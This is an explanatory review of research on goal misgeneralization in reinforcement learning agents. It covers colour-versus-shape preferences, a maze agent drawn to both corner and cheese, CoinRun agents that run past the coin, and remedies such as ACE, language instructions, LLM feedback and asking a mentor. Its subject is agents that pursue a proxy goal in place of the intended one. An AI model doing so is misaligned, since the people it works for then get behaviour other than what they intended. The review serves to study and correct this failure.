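Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, started from the original code and found a flaw in the test. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking made the line invisible in about half of them and the gem invisible in about a fifth.

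This makes the 89% harder to interpret. Suppose the two objects disappear independently, and the agent goes to whichever one it can see and picks at random if it sees neither. An agent with no preference would then reach the gem in 65% of mazes. One that always chose the gem when both were visible would reach it in 85%. The 89% still suggests a preference for the gem, but the right baseline is closer to 65% than to 50%.

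Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends and pure-coloured objects that stay visible. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000. Most set-ups had 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, and each agent played 1,000 test mazes. An agent on its way to one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they counted an 80% rate as a full preference.

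Most agents trained on a yellow line again preferred a yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line, but others trained the same way preferred the gem.

The likely reason is the way a computer stores colour. The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either of those channels. On a black background, its choice of channel determines what it can see in the test:

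| Channel the agent relies on | Red line | Green line | Yellow gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Visible | Invisible | Visible |
| Green | Invisible | Visible | Visible |

An agent that relies on the red channel cannot see a green line, so it goes to the gem. One that relies on the green channel sees both objects, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek think these agents are the ones that preferred the green line. If so, shape still matters to some agents when they can see both objects. The original game's textured backgrounds vary in strength across the three colours, which may be why red and green lines gave different results. With black backgrounds, the results for the two lines were much more similar.

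When the agents chose between a red and a green line on black, roughly equal numbers preferred each, so in terms of the odds above, the bias between the two channels was about one to one. An agent's choice between these lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the gem over the red line.

This explanation is incomplete. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background. They expected no misgeneralization because the line was visible only in the red channel, but the agents still split roughly evenly when offered a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers could not explain why.

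Some preferences were very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly competent. A researcher who trained five agents would almost certainly have missed this preference.

The seed sets both the network's initial weights and the training mazes, so these experiments cannot show which of the two produced the differences. But within each group, every agent trained with the same maze generator, rewards and causal graph, so no one could have predicted from the graph which agents would prefer the line.

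### When shape matters more than colour

Brown and Young found in 2026 that shape usually influenced their agents' choices more than colour did. They trained each agent to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, then offered it 276 pairs of objects in 100 mazes per pair. The agents' preferences were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted about 90% of an agent's choices on pairs not used to fit the scores, excluding near-ties.

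How strongly an agent preferred colour or shape depended on the object it was trained on. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Brown and Young fitted a model that describes such differences. It represents each object as a list of features, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the rest. A matrix M, fitted to the agents' choices, measures how much training on one feature raises the value of another. For an agent with no initial preferences, trained until its values settle on a goal g, the value of another object x relative to the goal is

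value(x) / value(g) = (x · M g) / (g · M g)

In the fitted matrix, the entry for "cross" with itself is 8.9, compared with 4.5 for "red" and 3.5 for "diamond". There are also smaller entries for pairs of different features. Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

| Trained on | Relative value of an object with the same colour | Relative value of an object with the same shape |
|---|---|---|
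| Red cross | Red diamond: 0.29 | Blue cross: 0.63 |
| Red diamond | Red cross: 0.42 | Blue diamond: 0.42 |

The model therefore predicts that shape matters more after training on a red cross, and that the two features matter equally after training on a red diamond. The agent trained on a red diamond favoured red more than predicted, so the model is only approximate. Across all 298 agents, it correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer in about 88% of cases, again leaving out near-ties. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with a single training goal, it still predicted the choices of agents trained on two goals in succession much better than chance.

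Researchers can therefore measure and partly predict inductive bias, at least in a small game. But Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, and the earlier study shows how much agents can differ when only the random seed changes. Brown and Young also used only one network design, a convolutional network, which other researchers had already found to favour shape in image classification.

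Object size may explain part of the disagreement with Langosco and colleagues. In Brown and Young's mazes, each object has a 16-by-16-pixel square. In the original yellow-line game, the visible objects in the largest mazes cover only one to four pixels after shrinking, and a two-pixel line has hardly any recognizable shape.

### A mouse that seeks both the corner and the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* that a single agent can pursue both the proxy and the true goal, whereas each agent discussed so far seemed to pursue only one. They studied an agent from Langosco and colleagues' region experiment, trained with the cheese placed randomly in the upper-right 5-by-5 region.

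Each maze in the sample had a decision square, where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner separate, so the mouse would not come across the cheese on its way to the corner. The sample also excluded mazes with the cheese inside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes. In others it went towards the corner, and in some it reached neither.

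Three distances helped to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as each of these grew. A statistical model that used all three predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese.

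The third distance, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese, is the most surprising, because an efficient mouse would consider only how many steps it has to walk. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby makes the mouse more likely to pursue it. The evidence for this is weaker than for the number of steps. In similar agents trained with regions of other sizes, the straight-line distance often had little or no effect, and in one agent a longer distance made reaching the cheese slightly more likely.

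The training levels explain part of this behaviour. When the cheese could be anywhere in a 5-by-5 region, a mouse earned its reward sooner if it noticed the cheese once nearby. The levels did not determine how far away this habit would still work, so inductive bias could affect that distance. Agents trained with the cheese in the exact corner or in a 2-by-2 region did not pursue cheese outside the 5-by-5 region.

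Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The mouse could therefore run past the cheese even though its network represented the cheese's position.

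### Why agents might favour the proxy

Langosco and colleagues suggest that a proxy may be easier to learn because it uses simpler features, or because agents achieve it more often than the true goal. Frequency may help explain why agents collect keys, but it can't explain the CoinRun result, because in standard levels agents reach the end and touch the coin equally often. In the yellow-line case, every yellow object is also a line.

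The best evidence that ease of learning matters comes from the cheese-on-a-dish game, where adding extra input grids for the dish made agents much more likely to pursue it. The rewards and object positions stayed the same, so only the way the network received the information changed.

For CoinRun, the evidence is less direct. In a standard level, an agent that moves right touches the coin without having to recognize it. This makes "move right" seem simpler than "go to the coin", but calling a goal simple because agents learned it would be circular. A fairer test would measure simplicity separately, by training some agents to reach the end of the level and others to reach the coin, in levels where the two are apart, and comparing how quickly they learn.

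A related idea is that agents learn positions more easily than appearances. The results from CoinRun and the corner maze fit this idea. But agents in the dish game learned to follow the wrong object even though neither object had a fixed position, so the failure doesn't require one. One could test the idea directly by making the coin larger or giving it its own input grid, while leaving it at the end of every training level. If agents then sought the coin more often when it was moved, its appearance must have been hard to learn in the original game.

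### ACE: two hypotheses and one human choice

*Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language*, a paper on classifiers, argues that preventing a model from relying on spurious correlations requires information beyond labelled data. An agent can also learn the right goal because its inductive bias happens to favour that goal, as some of the agents that chose the line did. But a designer who has only standard levels cannot tell whether this has happened. It is therefore worth asking what new information or preference a remedy adds if it leaves the training levels unchanged.

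The ACE agent in *CoinRun* gets its new information from levels with moved coins, although it receives no rewards there. Its training has five steps:

1. The agent trains on standard levels and records which situations brought a reward.
2. It explores levels with moved coins and saves images of them.
3. The algorithm compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It produces two hypotheses about the reward, which turn out to correspond to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.
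4. A person looks at one typical image for each hypothesis and picks the correct one.
5. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using the chosen hypothesis to calculate its own rewards.

A "prudent" version skips the human choice and aims for the highest average of the two hypothetical rewards. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

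| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE with the human choice | 71.70% |

The paper describes the last result as a more than fourfold improvement, because ACE beat the script by 16.2 percentage points and the standard agent beat it by 3.6. That ratio depends heavily on the script's score. ACE's rate of getting the coin was about 13 percentage points higher than the standard agent's. Prudent ACE achieved half of this gain, so the images of moved coins helped even without a human choice.

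ACE still missed the coin in 28% of levels. This figure is hard to judge without the score of an agent trained on the true reward with randomly placed coins.

The extra training also complicates the comparison, because only ACE practised in levels with moved coins. A useful control would give the standard agent the same practice, with a reward for reaching the end. However, ACE turned back for the coin in the level where the standard agent jumped against the wall, which suggests that the goal itself changed.

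The claim in the paper's title, to solve goal misgeneralization, goes well beyond what a test in one game can show. ACE is a proprietary algorithm, and two of the paper's five authors, including the first, list the company Aligned AI as their affiliation. An independent test would be more convincing.

The causal graph also shows the method's limits. If the images in step 2 had come from standard levels, every image would have shown the coin and the end of the level together. The algorithm might still have produced two hypotheses, but a person could not have used those images to choose between them. The person's choice provides only one bit of information, and it helps only if one of the two hypotheses is correct.

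### Goals and feedback in words

A designer might instead tell the agent in ordinary language what to pursue. Starace's master's thesis takes this approach. GitHub lists it as *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, under BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds where agents follow written instructions.

Whether an instruction adds information depends on how it varies during training. If every CoinRun level comes with the words "get the coin", an agent can ignore them, just as it could ignore the coin's coordinates. Alternating "get the coin" with "go to the end" would not help in standard levels either, because the same route satisfies both.

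The agent needs tasks where the words make a difference. In a maze with a yellow line, a red line and a yellow gem, it might receive any of these instructions:

| Instruction | What happens if it attends only to colour | What happens if it attends only to shape |
|---|---|---|
| "Go to the yellow line" | It may take the yellow gem | It may take the red line |
| "Go to the red line" | It succeeds | It may take the yellow line |
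| "Go to the yellow gem" | It may take the yellow line | It succeeds |

Only an agent that attends to both words succeeds every time. But these mazes are distinguishing levels, so adding them changes the training. Language could still help, because the agent might learn the words in one game and apply them in another. If it had learned "coin" from many tasks where coins lay in different places, the instruction could make it more likely to pursue the coin in CoinRun, even though the standard levels do not favour that goal. A language model that has already learned the word from text might provide some of the same preference, but the agent would still have to connect the word with the coin on the screen.

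A language model can also judge the agent's behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024), a large language model examines the agent's policies during training and suggests situations where the agent might fail. The agent then acts in those situations, and the language model's preferences about its behaviour are the basis for a new reward model. The agent trains further on its original data with that reward model.

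The language model provides the new information by predicting what the designer wants and suggesting new situations. The last step could still be a weakness in a game like CoinRun, because in standard levels even a reward model that valued only the coin would reward seeking it no more than running to the end. The method would have to reward the two behaviours differently along the way, or continue training in the new situations.

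### Asking for help

An agent could also keep its learned goal and ask for help in unfamiliar situations. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways for a CoinRun agent to decide when to ask a supervisor. Asking for help consistently improved the agent's performance.

The new information comes from the supervisor, who knows that the coin matters. The agent must ask at the right time, but it doesn't need to know what it has misunderstood. Trinh and colleagues found that agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so too late, after they had made a mistake.

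One would expect this of an agent that has learned to move right. When it runs past a coin in the middle of a level, the platforms and monsters look much as they did in training, and it has a clear best action. Its situation becomes unusual only when it reaches the end and the episode continues. By then it may be unable to get back to the coin.

Further investigation by Trinh and colleagues suggested that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. This is hard to reconcile with what Langosco and colleagues found, which was that their agent touched coins that had been moved more often than it would have if it could not see them. The two agents may have differed, or the coin's effect may have been too weak for Trinh and colleagues to detect.

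The maze agent reached its reward sooner by detecting nearby cheese, but a CoinRun agent trained on standard levels gains no such advantage from detecting the coin. Having the agent ask for help based on its internal state might therefore work better in that maze than in CoinRun.

For CoinRun, the designer could use a separate program to decide when to ask for help. A program trained to predict the positions of all the objects in standard levels, whether or not they affect the reward, should assign a low probability to a coin in the middle of a level. It could then request help while the agent still had time to reach the coin.
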